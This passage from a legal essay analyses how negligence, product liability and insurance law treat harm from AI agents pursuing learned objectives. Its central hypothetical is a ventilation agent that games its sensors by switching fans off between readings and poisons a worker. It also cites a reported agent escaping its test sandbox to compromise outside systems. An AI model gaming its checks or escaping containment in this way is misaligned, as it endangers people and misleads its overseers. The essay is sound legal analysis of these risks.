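(0.002 − 0.0002) × $2,000,000 = $3,600

in expected harm each year. That is $2,600 more than it costs, so leaving it out is careless.

These probabilities have to be the ones a reasonable engineer would have estimated beforehand, and they again depend on how specifically the behaviour is described. Suppose the risk of 1 in 500 comes from ten possible shortcuts that are equally likely to hurt someone. The agent might, for example, stop the fans between readings or blow clean air at the sensor alone. Against any single shortcut, the airflow safeguard saves only $360 a year, which doesn't justify spending $1,000. Whichever shortcut the agent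 learned, the developer could argue that it was too unlikely to be worth guarding against, and would win every time even though leaving out the safeguard was careless.

American courts have faced a version of this problem in proximate cause cases. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, describes two approaches. Under the "refocused-breach" approach, the harm the plaintiff suffered must be enough by itself to make the defendant's conduct careless. Under the "array-of-risks" approach, that harm need only be one of the risks that together make the conduct careless. Kowert reports that the second approach is the modern trend. The second also suits learned objectives much better, because a developer usually faces many unlikely failures that one safeguard would prevent. Even the first approach would help the ventilation developer only if a court counted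 each shortcut as a separate harm, and a court might well treat them all as poisoning by bad air.

The smaller figure applies to a narrow precaution. Suppose the developer's only available precaution was a $1,000 alarm that detects fans stopping between readings. It would have saved $360, so a reasonable company could have done without it.

Hindsight can distort both sides of the inequality, because after the accident the fans-off habit looks obvious and the remedy looks cheap. An expert for the worker could point out that taking sensor readings at random moments would have cost almost nothing. Kowert expects such arguments to persuade juries, since a new line of code sounds like a small burden, but warns that extra code may not fix a fault in a trained system. That warning applies less to the airflow safeguard, which works outside the learned part of the system. But a developer is entitled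 to have the jury count the cost of finding the problem as well as the cost of fixing it.

### The older worry about emergent behaviour

In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, the lawyer Curtis Karnow (1996) made an early case that negligence law would fail when a system's behaviour was not predicted. He imagined Alef, a network of software agents that directs air traffic. Alef is useful because it solves new problems by analogy with old ones, but some of its analogies will be bad. Because collision warnings sound long before a collision is imminent, it might learn to ignore them and route planes too close to obstructions. Or it might treat a sudden loss of altitude as a fuel problem when the plane has just avoided another aircraft.

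Each of these faults is easy to fix once people know about it, for instance with a rule never to reduce the distance between planes. But Karnow pointed out that people don't know about the faults in advance, and he thought that enough fixed rules of this kind would "eviscerate" the system. He concluded that courts should treat Alef's bad judgements as superseding causes, which are later events so unforeseeable that they relieve the original wrongdoer of liability. He compared the judgements to unexpected fog or storms.

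Karnow correctly states the rule that liability depends on whether the defendant should have foreseen the type of harm. But he then shifts to a more specific level of description, absolving the developers because Alef's "specific pathological judgment calls" are unforeseeable. The type of harm is a plane crash, which anyone who builds an air-traffic system would foresee. Karnow is more convincing when he says that a general expectation of "some undifferentiated damage" is not enough, but Alef's developers expected something far more definite.

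Karnow (2013), in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, also thought negligence and strict liability were probably insufficient for autonomous robots, although he did not count the drones of the time as autonomous. Rachum-Twaig (2020) argued that neither negligence nor product liability is adequate for robots whose actions are "almost inherently unforeseeable". Abungu summarises a similar argument by Yavar Bathaee that if a system's builders cannot foresee what it will do, we can hardly expect a reasonable person to. That is a fair point about what the system will do next, but its builders are often better placed than anyone to foresee the kinds of damage it could do.

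Kowert rejects the superseding-cause argument, although Abungu counts Kowert among those worried about it. Kowert says most courts now treat a superseding cause as an ordinary question of foreseeability, and that even a crime by a third party may be foreseeable. Kowert quotes Judge Richard Posner's example of a zoo that lets a tiger escape. The zoo cannot blame the tiger for the mauling, because the duty to keep tigers in exists to prevent maulings. A developer that trains an agent to find its own ways of saving energy is in much the same position if it has a duty to limit what the agent may do.

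Kowert's examples mostly involve other people's behaviour, such as a human driver who swerves at a self-driving car to see how it reacts. The ventilation case involves no such person. The agent did what training had shaped it to do, in the kind of building it was sold for, so the developer's argument for a superseding cause is even weaker.

On Kowert's account, developers could still argue that they did not breach their duty of care. A state can foresee that some motorists will speed or fall asleep, but it need not rebuild every curve to protect them, because the burden would be too great. It may still have to maintain a road shoulder. A developer could likewise argue that the only sure way to prevent learned misbehaviour is to stop using software that learns. Kowert doubts that this would persuade a court, and it would not when a similarly modest safeguard was available, as in the ventilation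 case.

### Foreseeable categories and general-purpose agents

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) replies most directly to the older worry that a harm cannot be foreseeable if the behaviour was not predicted. Herbosch argues that negligence law requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. AI systems are known to make errors, and the consequences can usually be inferred from the system's task. A medical system may misread a scan, and a self-driving car may hit something. Herbosch develops this argument mainly for deployers, who can foresee harmful output when they decide to rely on a system, but he extends it to developers. He then uses the Hand formula to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. Under that formula, more training or supervision is worth paying for until it costs more than the harm it prevents.

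This works well for the ventilation agent because it does one job. Its shortcuts were hard to list in advance, but someone could have listed most of the ways that job can hurt people: bad air, heat, cold and perhaps damp.

Herbosch limits the argument to "weak" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and accepts that more general systems might behave in ways that make even the category of harm unpredictable. That limit now matters more than his article suggests, because companies already sell agents that browse the web, write and run code, and operate other programs on a user's behalf. When a customer can give an agent almost any task, the developer can no longer tell from the task which injuries to expect. The same agent might delete hospital records or order the wrong chemical.

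Some categories remain predictable even for these agents, because they come from how developers train the system. A developer may not know whether its agent will work in a hospital or a warehouse, but it can know that the agent tends to exploit flaws in any scoring rule it faces. It is unsettled whether that is definite enough for a court. It is more informative than "something might go wrong", since it gives the developer reason to test for gaming and to warn customers not to rely on an automatic score alone. But the developer still does not know which victim to protect or how large the loss might be, which makes it hard to put numbers into the Hand formula.

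### Is opacity a choice?

Abungu offers a different reason for holding developers responsible, which is that they made AI systems opaque and unpredictable. Engineers always decide which parts of a problem to specify. When they use deep learning, they specify the goal mathematically and let training find the rules, which makes the system more accurate but harder to understand. With reinforcement learning, they also give up control over how the system reaches its goal. In Abungu's view, a company that made these trade-offs for commercial reasons should not escape liability by pointing to the resulting unpredictability.

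Abungu's remedy covers only personal injury claims against developers, and only for agents that work with little or no human oversight. Judges would treat any injury from such an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable at the duty stage. Breach and proximate cause would stay as they are. (Gabriel Weil, whom he cites, would have courts take a similarly broad view of foreseeability at the proximate cause stage.) In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital agent wrongly lowers a heart patient's priority for surgery, and the patient dies as a result. In a state whose courts look closely at the facts, the developer might win early on the ground that nobody could have predicted this scheduling error. Under Abungu's rule, the court would go on to consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

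The premise that opacity is a choice is true of some systems but not very informative about others. The ventilation developer could have written ordinary rules for the fans, giving up some energy savings for a controller that an engineer could read line by line. Abungu mentions decision trees, rule-based systems and small neural networks as more transparent options, but none of them could do the work of a general-purpose agent that writes software and follows instructions in plain English. Nobody yet knows how to make a transparent version of such an agent that works as well, so the developer's choice was whether to build it at all.

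Abungu comes close to conceding this. He describes how far researchers are from being able to read the internal workings of large networks, and writes that the choices behind their opacity "are the reason the technology functions as it does". He answers the objection that companies invest heavily in making their models interpretable by saying that they treat this as secondary to performance. That may be a fair criticism of their priorities, but it doesn't show that they turned down a transparent model that was available. Similarly, courts do not hold a carmaker negligent just for choosing to sell a machine that can kill people at speed. They ask whether it could have made the car safer at a reasonable cost.

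Opacity also explains less of the ventilation case than one might expect. A decision tree trained on the same flawed score could have learned the same habit, as a readable rule that keeps the fans off until four minutes before the next reading. An engineer who read that rule would have caught the problem, but one could also have caught it in the opaque version by plotting the fan speed minute by minute. The developer failed to foresee the habit because nobody checked what the fans did between readings. That is a decision about testing, which ordinary negligence law can address at the breach stage.

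Abungu's proposal may not need his premise. Herbosch notes that American law already recognises a general duty of reasonable care where there is a risk of physical harm to others. A developer that releases an agent into occupied buildings creates such a risk whether or not it could have used a simpler model. The general duty therefore gives judges a good reason to stop deciding at the duty stage whether a particular malfunction was predictable, and this reason applies equally to transparent systems.

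Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whose article Abungu discusses, object to removing foreseeability from the duty question. They argue that nobody can take precautions against a harm nobody can anticipate, so liability for it will not make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that the law also exists to compensate victims, and that his rule might encourage more transparent designs. A better answer, which follows from the arithmetic above, is that people often can take precautions against harms they cannot specify, because an airflow minimum or a spending limit works against failures nobody has imagined. The objection holds only where no such general safeguard exists.

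Abungu's rule would also leave developers with much of the same defence. A developer that loses before the judge can still tell the jury that the chain of events was bizarre and that no reasonable company would have tested for it. He accepts this and sees it as protection against excessive liability. The worker benefits because her case reaches the jury, with the test records in evidence.

### The UK statement of July 2026

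English law has a recent and unusually direct answer in a statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, the expert panel that treats AI systems as objects. The final version was due on 7 July 2026, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Six lawyers drafted the statement, according to the Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It does not bind courts, though lawyers expect judges to take it seriously.

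The taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI system causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". In the same passage, which Pinsent Masons quotes, the taskforce adds that much depends on the system's capabilities and limits, its autonomy, and how closely people supervised it or should have supervised it. This wording makes liability the usual result and unforeseeability the exception, though a claimant would presumably still have to prove her case in the ordinary way.

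The answer then depends on what counts as an act "of the kind in question", and judges have disagreed about similar questions before. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in the explosion that followed. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from the lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover slid into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because it treated an eruption as a different kind of event from a splash, which it accepted was foreseeable.

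The ventilation case is closer to *Hughes* than to the eruption in *Doughty*. The developer would want a court to treat the agent's habit of turning the fans off as unforeseeable, but the engineers' tests had already shown the agent gaming the same sensors in other ways, which makes that difficult to argue.

Companies further from the injury have a better defence. Suppose the ventilation developer had built its agent on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained and licensed. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce thinks the model's developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. So many uses are possible that a claimant may struggle to show any particular one was foreseeable. The law firm Freshfields reports that liability is more likely to fall on careless users and on developers of narrowly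 targeted applications. A&O Shearman places the application developer in a "squeezed middle", which may be liable to people downstream and have no contractual way to recover the money from the model's developer.

This reasoning concerns how the model is used, but a court could also consider how it behaves. A foundation-model developer may not know that a customer will use its model to control fans. But if the developer's own tests show that the model exploits badly designed scores, it can foresee that the model will do so in some customer's product. Reasonable care may then require only a warning to customers. Still, it would be odd if a company owed less care because it had sold a model with a known tendency into more industries.

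The taskforce is less confident about the most autonomous systems. It links greater autonomy to greater liability for developers, but it also acknowledges, in A&O Shearman's summary, that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy without developing the existing law. These can both be true because, as fewer people are involved, the developer becomes the obvious defendant, but what the system might do also becomes more varied and harder to describe in advance. An agent that chooses its own subtasks and works with other agents may cause a kind of harm that nobody had in mind. English negligence law would then leave the victim without a remedy unless judges extended it.

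### How published tests change what is foreseeable

Abungu explains that American courts judge foreseeability by what the defendant knew or should have known when it acted, and try not to consider what everyone learned afterwards. A company can therefore be at fault for an omission that would have been blameless a few years earlier.

The Hand formula shows how this happens. Suppose a careful engineer would at first have put the yearly risk of a poisoning at 1 in 10,000, and the airflow safeguard would have removed nine-tenths of that risk. The safeguard would have saved an expected $180 a year at a cost of $1,000, so leaving it out was reasonable. Then researchers publish tests in which similar agents game their sensors, and the reasonable estimate rises to 1 in 500. The building and the safeguard haven't changed, but the expected saving is now $3,600 a year. Leaving the safeguard out becomes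 careless once the estimate rises above about 1 in 1,800.

Publications can also change the other side of the calculation, because a paper that describes a working safeguard saves the next developer much of the cost of designing one. Once someone reports a specific shortcut, the risk is foreseeable even when described narrowly, so a claimant no longer needs to describe it broadly.

The example of the cleaning robot that hides its messes dates from 2016, and by 2026 engineers had published both the warning about closed valves and a design with a built-in minimum airflow. A specialist company that sells a ventilation agent after that would find it hard to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen the problem with the fans.

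Incident reports can also make similar harms foreseeable to other companies. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* recounts reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its controlled environment during security testing and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in pursuit of its assigned objective. California alleges in a lawsuit that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Whatever the court decides, a developer that runs a similar test next year can hardly argue that it never imagined an agent might escape.

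This gives companies some reason to keep quiet about what they find, or not to look. The "should have known" standard limits the advantage of not looking, since a developer that skips the tests its competitors run will probably be held responsible for what those tests would have shown. The standard does less to discourage secrecy, because an unpublished incident log makes the harm foreseeable to the company that holds it but not to a smaller competitor without access to it. The UK taskforce also says that an application developer that issues updates to reduce risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman finds this surprising but thinks developers will still issue the updates, because withholding them could itself be a breach and would make an injury more likely.

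As the published record of agent misbehaviour grows, fewer harms from learned objectives will be unforeseeable, and more cases will depend on whether the precautions were worth their cost. A developer that has read about many kinds of misbehaviour need not guard against all of them, just as a state need not rebuild every curve in its roads. But the developer will need to show that it considered the likely kinds and that the safeguards it left out would have cost more than the harm they would have prevented.

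## Does product liability ask whether the harm was an accident?

A developer that considered every likely kind of misbehaviour and chose its safeguards sensibly should win a negligence case, but it can still lose a product liability case over the same injury, because the court then examines the product and gives much less weight to the care people took in making it. The poisoned worker would have to prove that the ventilation agent was defective and that the defect injured her. She would not have to prove that anyone intended, expected or carelessly caused the poisoning, so the court would not have to decide whether it was an accident.

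A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect even if nobody could have foreseen it, but many states define a defective design or an inadequate warning partly by which risks were foreseeable. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on whether the court treats a learned objective as a manufacturing defect or as a defect in design or warning.

### Manufacturing or design?

Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. For example, a claimant harmed by a bad fan bearing needs no evidence about what the maker knew.

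The worker could try to use this rule by arguing that the developer intended an agent that keeps the air clean but shipped one that doesn't. Her argument has some force because training is random. A second training run might have produced a harmless agent, so the harmful one looks like a defective item from a production line.

But a court would probably use the developer's specifications, not its hopes, to decide what design it intended. The developer wrote the scoring rule, ran the training, tested the result and installed exact copies in 1,000 buildings. If hopes counted, every design defect would also be a manufacturing defect, since no carmaker wants its cars to roll over. A manufacturing claim fits better where one copy differs from the version the developer approved, perhaps because the installation corrupted a file.

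### The two American design tests

Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. For the ventilation agent, the obvious alternative is the same agent with a minimum airflow it cannot override. The safeguard costs $1,000 a year and prevents $3,600 of expected harm, so the agent without it is defective.

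This is the Hand formula again, and critics have long said that the design test is really a negligence test. Unlike a negligence plaintiff, though, the worker does not have to identify the manager who made the bad decision, and she can usually also sue a company that merely resold the software. But the developer can still argue that the risk was unforeseeable, and the two sides would then dispute how specifically to describe the risk, as they would in a negligence case.

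Some courts have removed foreseeability from the test. In *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine Co.* (1974), a sanding machine threw a sheet of fibreboard back at the worker feeding it. Oregon's highest court held that a product is defective if a reasonable seller who knew of its danger would not have sold it. The court assumed the seller had this knowledge, even if it did not. The ventilation developer would almost certainly lose under this test, because no reasonable company would knowingly sell an agent that lets the air turn poisonous between readings. Oregon has since moved to a different test, and the Restatement, by referring to foreseeable risks, rejects the assumption of knowledge.

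A product fails the older consumer-expectations test, from the Restatement (Second), if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. An office worker expects a ventilation system to leave her with breathable air, regardless of what engineers could have predicted. She didn't buy the system, but courts have extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders.

The developer would reply that ordinary people have no expectations about reinforcement learning. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), where a driver said the way her car crumpled had injured her ankles. The court reserved the consumer-expectations test for cases where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. For more technical questions, juries weigh the design's risks against its benefits. The worker has a decent answer, since she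 can have expectations about the air without having any about the software.

The consumer-expectations test works less well for general-purpose agents. Ordinary users learn from experience that these agents sometimes misbehave, so they may have no claim under the test when one does. A well-known tendency to misbehave could therefore protect the developer, although the same tendency makes the risk foreseeable under the alternative-design test.

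### What is an alternative design for a trained model?

Nobody designed the ventilation agent's behavior directly, so the worker's alternative design has to change something that people did choose, such as the scoring rule, the training situations or the controls around the model. The controls are the easiest to argue about in court, because an expert can add a minimum airflow to the existing agent, run it for a week and show that the air stays clean.

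It is harder to prove that a change to the training would have made the agent safer. Suppose the expert says that the sensors should have taken readings at random moments during training. Nobody can know what agent that would have produced without training one, and the new agent might find a different trick. So the expert trains ten agents this way, each starting from different random numbers. Eight keep the air clean, and two learn something as dangerous as the original habit.

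If the original agent had a yearly chance of 1 in 500 of causing a $2 million injury, its expected harm was $4,000 per building. The new method brings the average down to

0.2 × $4,000 = $800,

a saving of $3,200. Under the Restatement it is enough that the alternative would have *reduced* the risk, so if the new method costs $1,000 per building, the original design looks defective.

With a weaker method, the worker could prove a defect and still lose. Suppose only four of the ten new agents are clean. The method saves $1,600, which is more than it costs, so leaving it out was unreasonable. But the worker normally also has to show that the method would more likely than not have prevented her injury, and the chance that it would have is only 40%. A court could relax the rule on causation, as some have done in other settings where a defendant's fault made proof difficult. Otherwise developers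 could leave out any training method that prevents fewer than half of the injuries without being liable under this kind of claim.

An expert can train ten fan controllers, but only a few companies have the computers to retrain a leading general-purpose model. Claims about such models will therefore probably concentrate on filters, spending limits, approval steps and instructions, which an expert can test without retraining the model. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicit instructions substantially reduced gaming, which is useful evidence because an instruction is about the cheapest alternative design there is. The claimant's task is also easier in California, where, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

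The worker could also propose a fan controller with fixed rules as an alternative design, and a jury could compare its energy bills with the agent's. A claimant injured by a general-purpose agent usually can't propose a fixed-rule system, because courts seldom accept a different kind of product as an alternative.

### Garcia and the chatbot cases

None of these tests applies unless the software is a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, or anything else that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way. The best-known American ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. According to her complaint, he had become addicted to Character A.I., an app on which he talked to chatbots that played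 fictional characters. Character Technologies argued that the app was a service and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, that software is not a tangible good.

Judge Anne Conway started with the many cases in which courts had refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. The makers of violent games, for instance, were not strictly liable for what the games' content inspired a player to do. But in 2022 a Florida trial court had held that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product in a case where a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app's design for distracting the driver. Conway drew the same distinction between design and content, and held that Character A.I. was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of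 age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and chatbots programmed with human mannerisms.

This distinction is easy to apply to the ventilation agent, which expresses no ideas, but harder to apply to a system that learns how to talk. If training had taught a chatbot to keep lonely users online by encouraging their attachment, that tendency would be part of how the app works but would appear only in the chatbot's words. Conway partly avoided this problem by reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A claimant can use that reasoning to challenge learned behaviour by pointing to a missing safeguard that people could have added, but it helps her less if she cannot name one.

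Foreseeability also arose in the negligence claim in *Garcia*. The judge held that the defendants had a duty of care because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk of harm that they were in a position to control. She did not require the complaint to show that anyone had predicted these particular conversations.

*Garcia* is a narrow decision. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed the complaint's allegations were true and did not decide whether the app was defective. In July 2025 it refused to certify an immediate appeal, and the parties later settled. In January 2026 the parties in a similar case, *Montoya*, told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, according to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026). Other claimants have sued OpenAI, including the Raine family in California and, in June 2026,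 the state of Florida. Rinkerman, writing around the time of Florida's suit, thought it was too early to tell whether Florida was setting a trend or was an outlier. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like Garcia's might give claimants false hope.

Settlements make it harder for courts to work these rules out gradually. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general legal principles can handle AI without new statutes. *Garcia* partly supports him, because the judge extended a decision about a ride-hailing app to a chatbot without a new statute. But *Garcia* settled, so no jury had to decide which alternative design would have made the chatbot safe enough.

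### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lists software among the products it covers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.)

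The European Parliament and Council (2024) explain in the directive's recitals, the numbered reasons at its front, that the rules treat software the same whether it is on a device or in the cloud. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book. European courts may therefore yet face a problem with chatbots like the one in *Garcia*.

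A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but people can be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect. The developer of an unreliable agent therefore cannot as easily argue that the public expected little of the agent. The developer also cannot avoid liability by "listing all conceivable side effects", because under the recitals warnings are not enough to make a defective product safe.

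Courts must also consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Recital 32 reasons that people may legitimately expect a maker to design software to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that "designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" therefore remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. In negligence, the developer's best argument is that nobody could predict what the agent would do. Under this approach, that unpredictability is a feature of the product, and the developer is responsible for it. Abungu wants American judges to reach a similar result through the duty of care.

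The recital helps interpret the directive but creates no liability by itself, so a claimant must still show that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect. It is also mainly about systems that keep learning after release. The ventilation agent learned its habit in training and then stayed the same, but this makes the worker's case easier because the defect existed on the day of release. If the agent had learned the habit later, the developer might have argued that the defect arose after the sale. Article 11 removes that defence where the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates keeps that control.

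The directive also helps claimants prove their case. If the worker presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records and fan logs. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect after an "obvious malfunction", such as the recitals' example of an exploding glass bottle. That presumption is a poor fit for harm caused by a learned objective, which can occur without any visible malfunction. The ventilation agent, for example, ran smoothly and its readings were perfect.

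Another presumption suits the worker better. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, she need only show that one is likely, and the developer must then rebut the presumption. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and say she need not explain how the AI system works. They would also let a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The drafters probably had medical implants in mind, but the idea suits software well, because the agents in the other 999 buildings are exact copies.

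A company that supplies an underlying general-purpose model could be liable as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the fault lay in the design of the finished product, such as the ventilation developer's scoring rule. In English negligence law, a claim against the same company may fail earlier, on whether it owed a duty of care. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the company is unlikely to owe one for unforeseeable uses.

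The directive compensates natural persons only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use professionally. If a home assistant permanently deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of restoring them, but a company that loses customer records to the same agent has to rely on its contract or on national law. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as the unwanted Davos sponsorship.

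### Risks that science could not have discovered

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This development-risk defence is the nearest thing in the directive to a foreseeability test, but it is much stricter. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the manufacturer itself knew, so a small developer that never read the research on reward hacking is held to the same standard as the people who wrote it.

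The developer and the worker would disagree about whether a known tendency to misbehave defeats the defence. The developer would argue that this particular habit had to be discoverable, and the worker would argue that it is enough that such agents were known to exploit their sensors. Courts faced a comparable dispute under the 1985 directive. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection but had no test that could identify the infected bags. The English High Court rejected the defence because the risk was known. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in a 1995 case about a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack.

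By that reasoning, a developer that knows trained agents tend to game their scores cannot defend itself by saying it didn't know which trick its agent had learned. The comparison is imperfect because hepatitis is a specific danger, whereas "agents exploit flawed scores" covers anything from a made-up summary to a poisoned worker. A court might require a more specific known risk before it rules out the defence. Later English judges have also doubted parts of the blood decision, mainly its approach to defectiveness.

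The ventilation developer would lose on either view. The defence fails if the defect *could* have been discovered, and an engineer with a portable air monitor could have discovered this one in ten minutes. Unlike the blood service, which had no test for the bags, the developer had a single agent to examine and could study it for as long as it liked. The defence is stronger where a general-purpose agent misbehaves only in a rare combination of circumstances that no feasible test would have reproduced. Even then, the claimant would point out that whether a defect "could be discovered" depends on scientific knowledge, and that a test may be possible but unaffordable.

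A developer may also lose the defence after release, because the defence depends on the state of knowledge both at release and while the product remains within the manufacturer's control. The wording is a little ambiguous, but the natural reading is that a developer that can still update its agent has to keep up with the research. If a paper published two years after the sale reveals the habit, the developer probably cannot use the defence for a poisoning in the third year. Later research would not affect the defence of a company that sold a fan with no software in it, because the company gave up control when the fan left the factory.

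### Which countries have adopted the directive

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other states had draft laws. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament.

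A directive does not by itself give a private person a claim against a company. In a country that misses the deadline, a worker would have to rely on the old national law. Courts must read that law in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

States may also drop the development-risk defence within limits. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Finland's draft still excludes the defence, as Finland has long done, while Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several others keep it. Someone in Finland harmed by an AI system pursuing a learned objective would therefore not have to argue about whether science could have discovered the defect. Members of the European Parliament are split over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von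 der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### The UK's 1987 Act

The United Kingdom still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to implement the old directive. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and the usual view is that software supplied on its own is neither. Software built into a physical product is covered as part of it. If the ventilation agent came installed in a control box, the worker could claim that the box was defective. If the property company ran the same agent from the cloud, she would probably have to prove negligence, even if the agent was just as dangerous and the same party was in the best position to make it safer.

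The Act's version of the development-risk defence also looks more favourable to manufacturers, because it refers to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", which sounds like a negligence standard. The European Commission took the UK to the Court of Justice over this wording and lost in 1997, because it could not show that British courts would interpret the clause more generously than the directive allowed. In 2025 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began a review of the Act that includes its treatment of software and AI.

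Northern Ireland cannot wait for that review, because it has to implement the new EU directive by the same December deadline as the member states, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Once it does, a worker in Belfast poisoned by a cloud-based AI agent could bring a product liability claim, but a colleague in Bristol poisoned by the same agent probably could not.

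## Whose point of view decides whether an insured event was an accident?

A worker who wins her case will often be paid by the developer's insurer. The standard American general liability policy covers bodily injury and property damage from an "occurrence", which it defines as an accident. PropertyCasualty360's *What is an occurrence* (2023) reproduces the definition, which also includes continuous or repeated exposure to substantially the same "general harmful conditions". The policy excludes injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured", where "the insured" is the policyholder or anyone else the policy protects.

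Colorado Lawyer's *Colorado CGL Coverage A Demystified* points out that the policy does not define "accident." Courts have therefore supplied their own definitions, which depend heavily on whose expectations count.

### From "accident" to "occurrence"

Before 1966, standard policies covered injury "caused by accident", and insurers could argue that this meant a sudden event. The 1966 form replaced the phrase with "occurrence" and mentioned exposure to harmful conditions. According to PropertyCasualty360's *The Continuous Injury Trigger and Progressive Injury Exclusions* (2013), some people complained that even the new wording might require something sudden. A 1973 revision clarified that the exposure could last for months or years. This helps a worker who breathed bad air on and off all winter and cannot name the day she was hurt.

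The 1973 definition also required that the injury be neither expected nor intended from the policyholder's standpoint. In 1986 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the industry's standard forms, moved those words into a separate exclusion. This affects the burden of proof, because a policyholder generally has to show that a claim falls within the cover, while an insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. But the policyholder's knowledge can still matter to both questions, as vLex's *Section 10.8 Exclusion a—Injury Expected or Intended* (2015) explains. An insurer therefore has good reason to argue that there was no accident in the first place.

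Insurers limit cover to chance events because they could not price it otherwise. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 in 500 chance of facing a $2 million claim next year. An insurer expects two claims, costing $4 million, and can charge each company $4,000 plus expenses. A company that knows it will injure someone would be buying $2 million of cover for $4,000 at the others' expense. It could also injure people on purpose and have the insurer pay. Lawyers call the requirement of chance "fortuity". Harm caused by carelessness meets the requirement, since a careless company still does not know whether anyone will get hurt.

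### The victim's side

Under some rules, whether harm was an accident doesn't depend on what the person who caused it intended. In *Board of Management of Trim Joint District School v Kelly* (1914), for example, the House of Lords treated the killing of an Irish schoolmaster as an accident. Some of his pupils hid in a shed with hurley sticks and brooms, rushed out as he passed and hit him on the head, and he died the next day. A criminal court convicted two pupils of manslaughter, although they had planned the attack. His mother claimed compensation from the school under a statute that covered only injuries by accident.

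The Lords heard the case argued twice before deciding in her favour. Lord Dunedin, dissenting, thought that an accident was the opposite of design. According to *Accidental Murder*, a 1914 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past, Lord Loreburn, in the majority, gave the example of a railway guard hurt when "some ruffian" lays a log on the line. He said there was plenty of design in that, but for the guard it was still an accident of the job.

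Courts had been arguing about such cases for years. An English court had compensated the widow of a clerk whom a robber shot on a train, while Scottish judges refused compensation to a strike-breaker hurt in a riot. *Legal "Accidents"* (1928), also in Papers Past, raises the objection that nobody would say Desdemona died by accident. It answers with Lord Justice Farwell's view, from the clerk's case, that the horror of a crime makes people describe the whole event from the criminal's side. An agent's purposeful behaviour may have a milder version of that effect. When people say a machine "decided" to stop the fans, they can easily forget that neither the worker nor the developer decided that anyone should be poisoned.

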